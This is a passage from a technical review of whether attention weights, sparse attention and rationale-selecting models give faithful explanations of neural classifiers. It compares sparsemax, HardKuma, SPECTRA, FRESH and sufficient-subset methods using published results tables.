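Another correction considers the vectors that the weights multiply. In Pruthi and colleagues' model without an encoder, these vectors, rather than the weights, reflected the model's use of pronouns. *Contribution Weights* (2026) combines each attention weight with the relative size and direction of its vector. It removes growing shares of the tokens from school maths problems and measures how much worse the model predicts the text. The combined measure reflected the tokens' importance better than raw attention did at every removal rate, in every model and dataset tested.

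Other recent experiments have found large gaps between attention and causal effect. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a transformer that reads sequences of numbers describing elliptic curves, with one number per position. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention. The researchers measured each position's effect by swapping internal activations. Position 31 had the largest effect, although its attention weight was below 0.01 in the head they listed, and position 11 was not in the top ten. Attention correctly indicated that prime-numbered positions matter, but not which ones.

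*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines language models told not to use a particular word. In the cases where the model's tendency to use it was strongest, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model broke the rule and 0.012 when it followed it. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way, so these averages could not have predicted which attempts would fail. But they combine all the heads, and averaging could have hidden a difference in a few of them.

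## Whether sparse attention is more faithful than dense attention

A word with zero weight in sparse attention can still affect the model's decision, because attention weights multiply the encoder's vectors, and each vector usually contains information from several words. Sparse attention therefore only seems to support a simpler claim than softmax attention does, that words with zero weight didn't matter at all.

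### What a zero means after words have mixed

Suppose a classifier reads the review "plot was dull", and sparsemax puts all the attention weight on the first position, "plot". The encoder's vector at that position is a mix of 0.2 of "plot" and 0.8 of "dull". On their own, the final layer would score "dull" at −5 and the other two words at 0. The review therefore scores 0.8 × −5 = −4, giving it a 0.02 probability of being positive.

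Replacing "plot" with another neutral word changes nothing. Replacing "dull" with a neutral word raises the probability to 0.5, even if the attention weights stay the same. A zero in a mask over raw features at least rules out a direct effect, but a zero attention weight on "dull" doesn't, because "dull" reaches the final layer through the vector for "plot".

If the mixing is a simple weighted sum, as in this example, the share of word $j$ in what the final layer receives is

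$$\text{share}_j = \sum_i \alpha_i\, m_{ij}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on position $i$ and $m_{ij}$ is the share of word $j$ in the vector at that position. The weights of (1, 0, 0) become shares of (0.2, 0, 0.8). A word's share is zero only if it is absent from every vector in the support, so one non-zero weight can carry the influence of a whole document.

Real encoders heavily mix information from different words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each vector in BERT. After the first layer, a token's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6%, and it fell further in deeper layers. But the token usually remained the largest single contributor, and most of the rest came from nearby words. An attention map may therefore highlight the wrong word but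 still point to roughly the right part of a text.

Tracing how information mixes between tokens takes more than multiplying attention weights together. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) finds that parts of the network outside attention also affect the mixing. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) estimates how much each vector contributes to every other vector within a layer, then adds up all the paths from an input token to the final representation. A zero in one attention map removes only the paths that use that connection.

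Sparse attention does have the advantage that fewer alternative sets of weights can produce the same output. Brunner and colleagues prove that for texts of 66 tokens or more, infinitely many sets of attention weights in a BERT head produce exactly the same output. Their proof relies on every softmax weight being above zero and so able to move slightly in either direction. A weight of zero can only increase, which rules out some alternatives, and sometimes all of them if one position has all the weight. But even a unique set of weights can mislead a reader about the words, as in the "plot was dull" example.

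### Measuring the mixing in sparse models

Meister and colleagues tested whether sparse attention helps in practice. They trained classifiers on IMDb film reviews, single sentences from film reviews (SST), and internet posts about hockey and baseball (20News). Some models had a BiLSTM encoder, and others a small transformer with two layers and one attention head. The researchers compared softmax with sparsemax and also varied the sparsity gradually with sparsegen's parameter $\lambda$.

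They first measured how many words influence each encoded vector. For the vector $h_p$ at position $p$, they took the gradient of its length with respect to each input word and scaled the sizes of these gradients to sum to one. They then computed the entropy of the resulting shares $g_i$, divided by its maximum for a text of $n$ words:

$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \log g_i$$

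The result is 0 if a single word has all the influence and 1 if all words have equal influence. Shares of 0.2, 0 and 0.8, as in the example, give 0.46. These are the averages for the trained models:

| Model | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

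In a 180-word review, an entropy of 0.72 corresponds to equal influence from about 42 words. No attention function can produce a short list of influential words just by selecting a few such vectors.

Meister and colleagues also suggest that sparsity may encourage more mixing, but this table doesn't support that, since entropy was slightly lower with sparsemax in five of the six comparisons. Their other reason comes from models trained to have attention weights very different from the original's. When they kept the original BiLSTM's other parameters, accuracy on IMDb fell to 76%, but a completely new model with equally different weights reached 90%. They infer that the new model had moved information to other positions. This shows that a network can rearrange its information to suit unusual attention weights, but not that sparsemax causes this.

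### A contradiction in the published results

Meister and colleagues next tested whether, at least, only a few inputs are influential when attention is sparse. They computed the same kind of entropy for the words' influence on the final prediction and correlated it with $\lambda$. The correlations were all negative, from −0.41 to −0.94. Since a larger $\lambda$ makes attention sparser, influence became more concentrated as attention became sparser. But in the text they conclude the opposite, that entropy increases with sparsity.

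The version that Meister and colleagues published in the conference proceedings in 2021 has the same numbers and the same sentence. Either the signs in the table are wrong or the sentence misreads them, so this result is not reliable evidence that sparse attention spreads influence over more words. The weaker finding doesn't depend on the sign. Meister and colleagues describe the entropy as quite high for all models and settings, so sparse attention did not reduce the influential inputs to a small set.

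### Falling correlations and the problem of ties

Finally, Meister and colleagues repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention weights with other importance scores, using Kendall's $\tau_b$. On IMDb, the correlation between attention and the importance of the input words fell as $\lambda$ rose. They conclude that sparsity may, if anything, make attention less faithful. Their comparison of softmax with sparsemax on all three datasets is more mixed. In each cell, the first number is for softmax and the second for sparsemax:

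| Model and dataset | Words, by gradient | Words, by leave-one-out | Encoded vectors, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.36, 0.31 | 0.31, 0.25 | 0.77, 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, 20News | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.17, 0.23 | 0.78, 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.34 | 0.80, 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67, 0.44 | 0.20, 0.21 | 0.76, 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.54, 0.47 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.62, 0.76 |
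| Transformer, SST | 0.72, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.30 | 0.89, 0.88 |

For the words, the correlation was lower with sparsemax in seven comparisons and higher in five. It fell most for the transformer on IMDb and rose most for the BiLSTM on SST.

Even the clear trend on IMDb is hard to interpret, because ties among zero weights limit the $\tau_b$ that a sparse mask can reach. With 13 non-zero weights in a 180-word review, the limit is 0.37. Sparsemax can produce masks of about that length, since a similar BiLSTM in another study averaged 12.9 words on IMDb. If Meister and colleagues' BiLSTM masks were as short, their correlation of 0.31 would be close to the maximum. Ties alone could therefore have caused the falling correlation.

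Ties have the opposite effect when we rank the encoded vectors. In the BiLSTM, a vector with zero weight has no effect on the output, so its importance is also zero and it ties for last in both rankings. With 13 non-zero weights out of 180, $\tau_b$ would be about 0.97 even if the order of the 13 were random. So the jump from 0.77 to 0.98 on IMDb comes mostly from the zeros. Sparse attention does identify exactly which vectors the final layer used, but we can't infer from those vectors which words mattered.

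### Guessing the output from a few words

Treviso and Martins had reached a more favourable verdict on sparse attention in 2020, using a different test. They treat an explanation as a message. A classifier $C$ makes a prediction from a text, an explainer picks out some of the words, and a "layperson" $L$ receives only those words, in no particular order, and guesses what the classifier predicted. The communication success rate is the share of correct guesses over $N$ texts:

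$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,C(x_n) = L(m_n)\,\bigr]$$

where $m_n$ is the message about text $x_n$, and the bracket counts 1 if the guess matches and 0 if not. A guess is right if it matches the classifier, even when the classifier is wrong. In most of the experiments the layperson was a simple linear model that they trained on such messages.

The classifiers were BiLSTMs with attention. Besides IMDb and SST, the tasks were to tell world news from business news (AgNews), to predict one of five ratings for Yelp reviews, and to classify SNLI sentence pairs. For SNLI, the message came from the premise and the layperson also received the whole hypothesis. The table gives success rates in percent:

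| Words in the message | SST | IMDb | AgNews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Softmax classifier* | | | | | |
| Random | 69.41 | 67.30 | 92.38 | 58.27 | 75.83 |
| Highest gradient × input | 79.35 | 86.30 | 96.49 | 70.54 | 76.74 |
| Erasure | 80.12 | 92.17 | 97.31 | 78.72 | 77.88 |
| Highest attention | 84.18 | 93.06 | 97.59 | 81.00 | 78.66 |
| *Sparsemax classifier* | | | | | |
| Highest attention | 85.23 | 93.34 | 95.92 | 82.50 | 82.89 |
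| Whole support | 85.23 | 93.24 | 95.92 | 83.55 | 82.04 |

Messages had at most 5 words for SST, 4 for SNLI and 10 for the other datasets, except in the last row, where sparsemax set the length. The sparsemax support averaged 2.6 words on SST, 12.9 on IMDb, 4.1 on AgNews, 23.9 on Yelp and 8.3 on SNLI. It was less than 5% of an average IMDb review but more than half of an average SNLI premise.

For the softmax classifier, erasure matched attention more closely than gradients did, partly because erasure repeatedly removes the word with the highest attention and reruns the classifier to find the next one.

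Comparing softmax with sparsemax is much harder. Treviso and Martins warn that success rates are comparable only between explainers of the same classifier, and softmax and sparsemax give two different classifiers. One may be easier to predict. For example, a classifier that called every review positive would have a success rate of 100% with any message. Random words already gave 92.38% on AgNews, and there is no such baseline for the sparsemax classifier. We therefore can't attribute sparsemax's lead of about one point on SST, or its deficit on AgNews, to the exact zeros.

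The last two rows allow a fair comparison because both explain the sparsemax classifier. One uses all the words with non-zero weights, and the other uses a fixed number of the highest-weighted words. On Yelp, using all the words with non-zero weights did about a point better, with more than twice as many words. On SNLI, the four highest-weighted words did slightly better. With sparsemax, a developer doesn't have to choose the explanation's length, but the length it produces isn't consistently better than a fixed one.

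Results with people were similar. Two annotators per task guessed the classifier's output for 200 texts from a cloud of shuffled words. With five words per IMDb review, they were right 89.25% of the time for softmax attention and 89.00% for sparsemax. With four words per SNLI premise, they were right 72.00% of the time for softmax and 68.25% for sparsemax. When they saw every word with nonzero sparsemax weight, their accuracy was 87.75% on IMDb and 72.25% on SNLI. The warning about different classifiers applies here too, but these results are not evidence that people learned more from sparse attention.

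### Why the two verdicts differ

Treviso and Martins claim that built-in sparse attention is more faithful, but their experiments don't test this. The experiments measure communication success, which they describe in the published paper as a criterion for how plausible an explanation is. Meister and colleagues instead examined whether the attention weights match the influence of the inputs.

A message can be faithful to the classifier without helping the recipient guess its prediction, and the reverse is also possible. In "plot was dull", sparsemax sends "plot", which would help nobody guess the prediction. An explainer that ignored the classifier and always sent the most emotional word would do much better. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a classifier had learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. "Iran" would be a faithful message, but a person who received it would have no reason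 to guess "negative". A trained layperson might learn the association and guess correctly, so the score for the same message depends on who receives it.

The results are therefore compatible. On IMDb, a BiLSTM's sparsemax weights can have a low rank correlation with input importance even when the selected words indicate whether the review is positive. Film reviews contain many words that indicate sentiment, and an explainer needs to find only one or two of them, whether or not the classifier relied on them.

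### An explainer trained to communicate

Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer and a layperson together to maximise success. The explainer, a separate network with sparsemax attention, had to explain the softmax classifier. They took three precautions to keep the explainer and layperson from developing a trivial code. They barred the explainer from sending common function words such as "the". They hid the classifier's prediction from it at first, and even by the end of training they gave it the prediction only 20% of the time. They also added a loss term that rewarded it for reproducing the average of the classifier's internal vectors.

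| | Human success (%) | Machine success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb, softmax attention | 89.25 | 93.00 |
| IMDb, trained explainer | 96.75 | 98.50 |
| SNLI, softmax attention | 72.00 | 76.50 |
| SNLI, trained explainer | 58.00 | 93.50 |

On IMDb, people guessed the classifier's predictions more accurately from the trained explainer's messages than from any other method's, though the messages averaged 2.7 words. For a positive review of a documentary about carnival beads, the explainer sent "great" and "excellent". Those words make the prediction easy to guess, and they may well have influenced the classifier. But the explainer would score just as well for sending them if the classifier had relied on something else. Its messages had a word overlap of 0.20 with those from the classifier's own attention, partly because they were shorter. The training term meant to encourage faithfulness doesn't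 guarantee it, since a network can match the average of another network's internal vectors and still choose different words.

On SNLI, the trained layperson guessed 93.50% of predictions correctly from the messages, but human annotators given the same messages guessed only 58.00% and marked themselves unsure on 65% of the examples. The layperson had learned to use information in the choice of words that people could not, so higher success made the messages more informative to the layperson without making them good explanations for anyone else.

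Giving the explainer more access to the prediction made this worse on IMDb. When it always received the prediction by the end of training, machine success on the validation set reached 99.92%, compared with 93.04% when it never did. The entropy of its vocabulary fell from 6.16 to 3.72, which means it kept reusing a much smaller set of words.

*Selective Sparsity for Explainability with Applications to Translation Quality Estimation* (Treviso, 2023) describes a later test by Pruthi and other researchers that prevents such codes. A student model receives explanations while it learns to imitate the classifier, but has to predict the classifier's outputs on new inputs without them. Attention-based explanations still did best. This result is better evidence that attention contains useful information about a classifier, but the test still measures how much a student learns and doesn't isolate the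 effect of exact zeros.

### Sparse attention without mixing

Pandey and Vashisht tested sparse attention on images, in a model that doesn't mix its inputs before attention. Each example contained nine small photographs. One showed a car, a plane or a bird, and the model had to identify which. The other eight came from seven irrelevant classes. The model scored each photograph separately, averaged the photographs using the resulting weights, and classified the average. During training it received the correct class but not the position of the relevant photograph.

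Only that photograph contains information about the answer, so an accurate model must depend on it. Pandey and Vashisht measured how often it had the highest score:

| What attention averages | Function | Accuracy (%) | Relevant photograph first (%) | Photographs with weight above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | Softmax | 95.04 | 79.77 | 4.2 |
| Raw images | Softmax, entropy penalty | 94.76 | 79.97 | 3.5 |
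| Raw images | Sparsemax | 95.80 | 91.43 | 1.9 |
| Raw images | Spherical softmax | 95.17 | 91.07 | 2.6 |
| Sixth-layer features | Softmax | 95.12 | 86.21 | 4.7 |
| Sixth-layer features | Softmax, entropy penalty | 95.39 | 83.64 | 3.6 |
| Sixth-layer features | Sparsemax | 94.23 | 85.54 | 2.5 |
| Sixth-layer features | Spherical softmax | 95.07 | 91.34 | 4.8 |

With raw images, sparsemax found the relevant photograph far more often than softmax did, at about the same accuracy. This is the best result for sparsemax in any of these studies. But the advantage disappeared when attention averaged features from the sixth layer instead, and networks in practical use also average features from later layers. Sparsemax also had no advantage on a second dataset, made of artificial points. With raw inputs, softmax scored 77.8% and sparsemax 77.1%. With features from a hidden layer, softmax scored 87.0%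 and sparsemax 87.2%.

Sparsity itself may not have caused the gain. The entropy penalty made softmax more concentrated without improving it. Spherical softmax, which squares the scores and divides each square by their sum, did about as well as sparsemax on raw images. On sixth-layer features it did best, even though it spread its weight over more photographs than any other method.

A smaller example shows how an accurate model can highlight the wrong item. The relevant item belonged to one of three classes, and the trained model gave it a high score when it came from two of them. For the third class, an irrelevant item usually scored higher. The classifier could still recognise this class because its average differed from those of the other two. The classifier was right every time, but the relevant item scored highest in only about 67% of cases. Pandey and Vashisht compare this to explaining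 the label "dog" by a patch of blue sky.

### Reducing the mixing instead

If mixing causes most of the trouble in text models, changing the encoder is a more direct remedy. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) adds a training penalty when the vectors at different positions are too similar. *The elephant in the interpretability room* reports that, with this change, removing the vectors with the highest attention weights changes the model's decisions more easily.

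*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) penalises the distance between each word's embedding, which enters the encoder, and the encoded vector at that word's position. The models classified about as well as before, but shuffling their attention weights or making them equal did more damage. According to *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022), this is because recurrent encoders otherwise tend to produce very similar vectors at every position, so it hardly matters which ones attention selects.

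A faithful explanation needs more than greater sensitivity to the weights, and *Staying True to Your Word* treats the link between a high weight and an important word as a separate question. But the approach addresses the failure in "plot was dull". If the vector for "plot" contained information only about "plot", a zero weight on "dull" would at least rule out a direct effect. Sparsemax can't achieve this alone, because it operates after the encoder has mixed information from different words.

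### Evidence from 2026

Recent experiments don't repeat either of the two main studies, but some address a similar question. *Sparse Token Routing in Efficient Transformers* (2026) ran a deletion test on 200 biomedical questions. Removing the tokens that its sparse model ranked highest produced an average drop of 0.328, compared with 0.006 for the lowest-ranked ones. For BERT's ordinary attention, removing the highest-ranked tokens produced a drop of 0.294. The highest-ranked tokens clearly matter to the output of both models. The gap between the models is small and could reflect other differences between the networks, such as how confident they are or how much they react to any deletion. The sparse model also doesn't use sparsemax.

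Other work examines the network's internal connections rather than input words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, credits sparse attention training with making attention patterns interpretable, and lists the need to fine-tune an already trained model as the training's main limitation. One method it covers, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, keeps only about 0.4% of the attention connections. So few connections are much easier to follow, but the vectors they connect can still contain information from many words.

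*Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) includes a control that the text studies lacked. It replaces softmax with entmax in the last layer of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and measures how well the model labels each region of an image. Entmax improved the labels, but a random mask that removed the same number of entries did not, so the gain depended on which entries entmax removed. Accurate labels are not evidence of a faithful explanation, but the same control would work for text. Within a single trained model, researchers could compare the effect of deleting the words in a sparse mask's support with the effect of deleting the same number of random words. This would avoid both the ties in Kendall's measure and the problem of comparing different classifiers.

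## Models that give the predictor only the selected inputs

In "plot was dull", a zero attention weight on "dull" didn't keep the word out of the decision, because the encoder had already mixed it into the vector for "plot". Some models avoid this by masking the words before they reach the predictor's encoder. The selector computes a mask $z$ from the whole text $x$, and the predictor receives only the masked words:

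$$z = \mathrm{selector}(x) \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{predictor}(z \odot x)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each word's vector by its mask entry. If the mask keeps only "plot", the predictor cannot use "dull" directly. Its encoder can still mix words, but only the selected ones. The selector receives the whole review, however, so "dull" can still change the prediction by changing the mask.

### Sampled binary gates

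Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, gave every word a gate that is either open (1) or shut (0). The selector computes a probability for each gate and draws the gates at random during training. In the simpler of two versions the draws are independent, and in the other each gate also depends on the earlier ones. The training cost is the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the selection:

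$$\lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t \lvert z_t - z_{t-1} \rvert$$

The first term counts selected words, and the second counts switches between selected and unselected text. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$ for beer reviews. The penalty is then $7\lambda_1$ for three adjacent words in the middle of a review and $15\lambda_1$ for three scattered words.

An average beer review has 145 words and therefore more than $10^{43}$ possible selections, far too many to compute the expected cost exactly. A gate that jumps between 0 and 1 also has no useful derivative. Lei and colleagues instead estimate the gradient from a few sampled selections, using

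$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}(z)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{cost}(z)\, \nabla \log p(z \mid x)\bigr]$$

This method, called REINFORCE, gives the correct gradient on average, but its estimates are noisy. Suppose the gate on "dull" is open with probability 0.5, and the cost is 0.1 if it is open and 0.9 if it is shut. The gradient for the score that sets this probability is 0.05 when the sampled gate is open and −0.45 when it is shut. The average is −0.2, so training raises the score on average. But a step based only on the open sample would lower the score, even though opening the gate gives the lower cost.

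### Gates with exact zeros and ones

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced these gates with ones that can also take values between 0 and 1, so that ordinary gradients can pass through them. Their HardKuma gate starts from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 and has the cumulative distribution function

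$$F(k) = 1 - (1 - k^a)^b$$

The selector computes $a$ and $b$ for each word. The model draws a value $k$, stretches it to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The result is the word's gate, which is exactly 0 with probability $F(0.1/1.2)$ and exactly 1 with probability $1 - F(1.1/1.2)$. With $a = b = 0.5$, these probabilities are about 0.16 and 0.21. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 3$, the probability that the gate is 0 rises to about 0.64.

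A sample strictly between 0 and 1 passes a gradient back to $a$ and $b$. A sample at exactly 0 doesn't, but the next pass draws a new sample, so a dropped word can return more easily than a feature outside sparsemax's support. The model can compute the expected number of selected words exactly, by summing $1 - P(z_i = 0)$ over all words. To aim for a chosen length, Bastings and colleagues penalize the gap between this expected length and the target, with a weight that rises as long as the model selects too many words.

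In the trained model, each gate is 0, 1 or a value in between, whichever outcome is most likely. If the most likely outcome is a value in between, the gate takes the mean of the original distribution, which is 0.53 when $a = b = 0.5$. HardKuma masks are therefore not always binary, and a partly open gate rescales a word's vector much as a TabNet weight rescales a feature.

On film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, the HardKuma model was 45.84% accurate using about 40% of the text. The model with sampled binary gates reached 42.22%, and a model given the full text reached 47.4%.

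### A budget instead of a fixed total

Sparsemax can also mask words before the predictor's encoder, where a zero weight blocks the direct route just as a shut gate does. But its weights must sum to one, so if ten words have equally high scores, sparsemax gives each a weight of 0.1, while ten gates can all be fully open. Gates can also all be shut, which sparsemax doesn't allow. Guerreiro and Martins (2021) point out in *SPECTRA* that the fixed total makes it hard to control how many words sparsemax selects.

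SPECTRA sets a budget $B$ instead. It uses LP-SparseMAP, an extension of SparseMAP that can combine several constraints. Without SPECTRA's bonus for selecting neighbouring words, the mask is the solution of

$$\max_{z}\ \ s \cdot z - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2 \qquad \text{with } 0 \le z_i \le 1 \text{ and } \sum_i z_i \le B$$

where $s$ is the score vector. The solution is $z_i = \min(1, \max(0, s_i - \tau))$. The threshold $\tau$ is zero if the weights already fit the budget, and otherwise it is just high enough to make them fit. For the loan applicant's scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5, the masks are:

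| | Income | Age | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax, or a budget of 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget of 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Budget of 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

A budget of 2 gives three features some weight here because it limits the total weight rather than the number of features. After training, Guerreiro and Martins divide the scores by 0.001, which largely removes this difference and changes the mask to (1, 1, 0, 0). Training needs no sampling, but each pass through the IMDb film reviews took 600 seconds, compared with 120 for sparsemax.

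### Training the predictor on another model's selections

When a selector and a predictor are trained together, the selector at first picks words almost at random. The predictor may adapt to those words, and training then reinforces the selector's choice of them. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) lists this among six common problems with such models. Another is that the model gives only one rationale, not a separate one for each class.

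Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid joint training. Their method, FRESH, has three stages:

1. Train a support model on the full texts and score each word, for example by its attention weight or gradient.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the passage of a set length with the highest total score.
3. Train a new predictor from the extracted text and the original labels, and use only extracted text for its predictions too.

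All the models in their comparison used BERT or a close relative. The table gives F1 scores for the best version of each method:

| Task | Text kept (%) | Full text | FRESH | Sampled gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 20 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| News topics | 20 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Results of medical trials | 10 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
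| Questions about a passage | 20 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The loss from discarding most of the text was small except on SST, where 20% of an average sentence is only three or four words. With a different scoring method, *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) found that FRESH could slightly outperform the full-text model on Yelp reviews, with an F1 of 97.1 against 96.9.

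HardKuma did much worse than FRESH in Jain and colleagues' tests, with an F1 of 0.60 on SST. This was probably partly because they forced its rationales to a fixed length after training and did not search for good settings. Guerreiro and Martins tuned the settings, let the gates determine the length and got 0.80, even with a smaller network. They describe using HardKuma's own rule for the gates as critical to its performance.

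### Accuracy, length and human highlights

Guerreiro and Martins compared the main methods using the same kind of network. For hotel reviews, the task was to predict how the reviewer rated the location. Agreement is the F1 score between the selected words and the sentences that people had marked as relevant. All figures are averages over five training runs:

| Method | SST (F1) | Hotels (F1) | Hotel text selected (%) | Agreement, hotels | Agreement, beer |
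|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.83 | 0.87 | 100 | – | – |
| Sampled gates | 0.76 | 0.66 | 15 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| HardKuma | 0.80 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Sparsemax | 0.82 | 0.89 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| SPECTRA | 0.80 | 0.91 | at most 15 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

Sparsemax predicted hotel ratings almost as well as SPECTRA, but its selections agreed far less with the text people marked. Much of that gap could come from how much text each method selects. People marked about 10% of a hotel review. A method that selects 3% can reach an agreement of only 0.46, even if every word it selects is inside the marked sentences, while a method that selects 9% can reach 0.95. Sparsemax's low score therefore doesn't establish that it chose the wrong words.

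The beer results show that a model can score well on this task without a useful rationale. HardKuma's agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.90 across the five runs, and in at least one run it selected almost nothing. Yet its squared error never exceeded 0.020, compared with an average of 0.019 for the full text.

The length of a rationale is also partly arbitrary. On IMDb, SPECTRA had an F1 of 0.891 with a budget of either 2% or 20% of the text. Someone who received the shorter rationale might conclude that a few words decided the prediction, but the two models' F1 scores give no reason to prefer either length.

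Bastings and colleagues measured agreement on beer reviews in another way, as the percentage of selected words that fall inside the marked sentences:

| Method | Look | Smell | Feel in the mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention, top words | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Sampled gates | 94.8 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

Each method selected about 13% of the text for look and 7% for the other two. These figures are impressive, but they measure plausibility. People marked the sentences that discuss a beer's look, and a model might predict the rating for look from something else. The marks contain no information about how these models work, because they came with the dataset in 2012, years before anyone trained the models.

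In the full set of reviews, the ratings for different aspects of a beer have an average correlation of 63.5%. A model could therefore predict the rating for look partly from praise of the taste. A faithful rationale would then include the words about taste, which would lower its agreement with human annotations. Lei and colleagues expected this correlation to cause problems for their model, so they trained on a subset of reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. The high agreement they report depends partly on that choice. A model trained on ordinary reviews might produce rationales that agree less with human annotations but are just as faithful.

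Jain and colleagues tested plausibility more directly by asking people to judge the sentiment of film reviews from extracts. Readers were right for 92% of reviews when they saw FRESH's passages, and for 84% when they saw random passages of the same length. Film reviews are so repetitive that almost any long extract is enough to identify the sentiment. The readers were also guessing the correct label rather than the model's prediction, so even a perfect score would not have shown that they understood the model.

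### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

Jain and colleagues call FRESH's rationales faithful by construction because the predictor receives no other text. Jacovi and Goldberg report that researchers generally accept this as the meaning of "faithful" for such models. This guarantee is stronger than any that attention offers. If two reviews produce the same extract, they get the same prediction, whatever else they contain. This holds even if the support model's scores are not faithful.

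But the guarantee covers only the predictor, so an unselected input can still decide the outcome by affecting what the selector picks, as postcode does in the loan model. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH "cannot readily say why this specific rationale was selected", and that it is also unclear how the predictor uses the extract. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) objects mainly to the selector, and concludes that it is unclear what kind of interpretability these models provide, if any.

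This gap matters when people use rationales for debugging. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a developer who uses highlights to separate errors where the model selected the wrong text from errors where it made the wrong prediction from the right text. This works only if the selector finds relevant text and leaves the decision to the predictor. In the "Iran" example, the selector had already made the decision, so the developer would look for the error in the wrong part of the model.

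The guarantee covers only the predictor, so the extract may not be sufficient for the whole model, which also includes the selector. Suppose FRESH keeps 20% of every text. It extracts 20 words from a 100-word review, and the predictor classifies the review as negative. If someone submits those 20 words as a new review, the model extracts only four of them, and the prediction could change.

With tabular data, a developer also has to decide what the predictor receives in place of a missing feature. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) shows that several selector models, including INVASE and Lei and colleagues' model, are versions of one general model that differ partly in this choice. Most replace missing features with a constant such as zero. Senetaire and colleagues instead draw several plausible values given the selected features and average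 the predictions, which gave more reasonable selections in their experiments. If the selector left out a loan applicant's debt, the bank would average its predictions over the debts of people with similar incomes and ages. The predictor still wouldn't receive her actual debt, but its output would depend on what the gap-filling model had learned about such people.

### Networks trained to output sufficient subsets

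Two methods from 2025 reverse the order by having the network first make a prediction from the whole input and then select a subset that should be enough to reproduce it. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed a similar order in 2020, called predict-select-verify, so that highlights would serve as evidence for a decision already made.

Bassan, Gur and Eliav (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, call their method sufficient subset training. The network has one output for the prediction and another that gives each feature a value between 0 and 1. Features with a value of at least 0.5 form the subset $S$. The network then processes a second input, in which the features in $S$ keep their values and the rest take replacement values $z$. The subset is sufficient if the predicted class stays the same:

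$$\arg\max_j f(x_S;\, z_{\bar{S}})_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j$$

Bassan and colleagues use three versions of this definition. In the baseline version, $z$ is fixed, for example at zero. In the probabilistic version, $z$ is random and the class has to stay the same with at least a chosen probability. In the robust version, the class has to stay the same under every change to the other features up to a fixed size. Training adds two terms to the usual loss. One penalizes a second prediction that differs from the first, and the other penalizes large subsets.

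They prove that finding the smallest sufficient subset is NP-complete even for the baseline version, so the network learns to produce small subsets rather than the smallest ones. "Sufficient" in the table is the share of test examples whose subset passed the test, and the last column compares accuracy with that of an ordinary network:

| Data | Other features become | Subset size (%) | Sufficient (%) | Accuracy (points) |
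|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | A placeholder | 28.96 | 98.05 | −0.89 |
| IMDb | Random words | 49.70 | 95.67 | −0.87 |
| SNLI | A placeholder | 39.00 | 95.88 | −0.32 |
| SNLI | Random words | 53.69 | 95.35 | −0.61 |
| Handwritten digits | Zero | 23.69 | 96.52 | −1.26 |
| Handwritten digits | Random values | 0.65 | 99.11 | +0.36 |
| Handwritten digits | Slightly changed (worst case) | 1.42 | 99.28 | +0.15 |
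| ImageNet photos | Slightly changed (worst case) | 0.46 | 80.88 | −4.7 |

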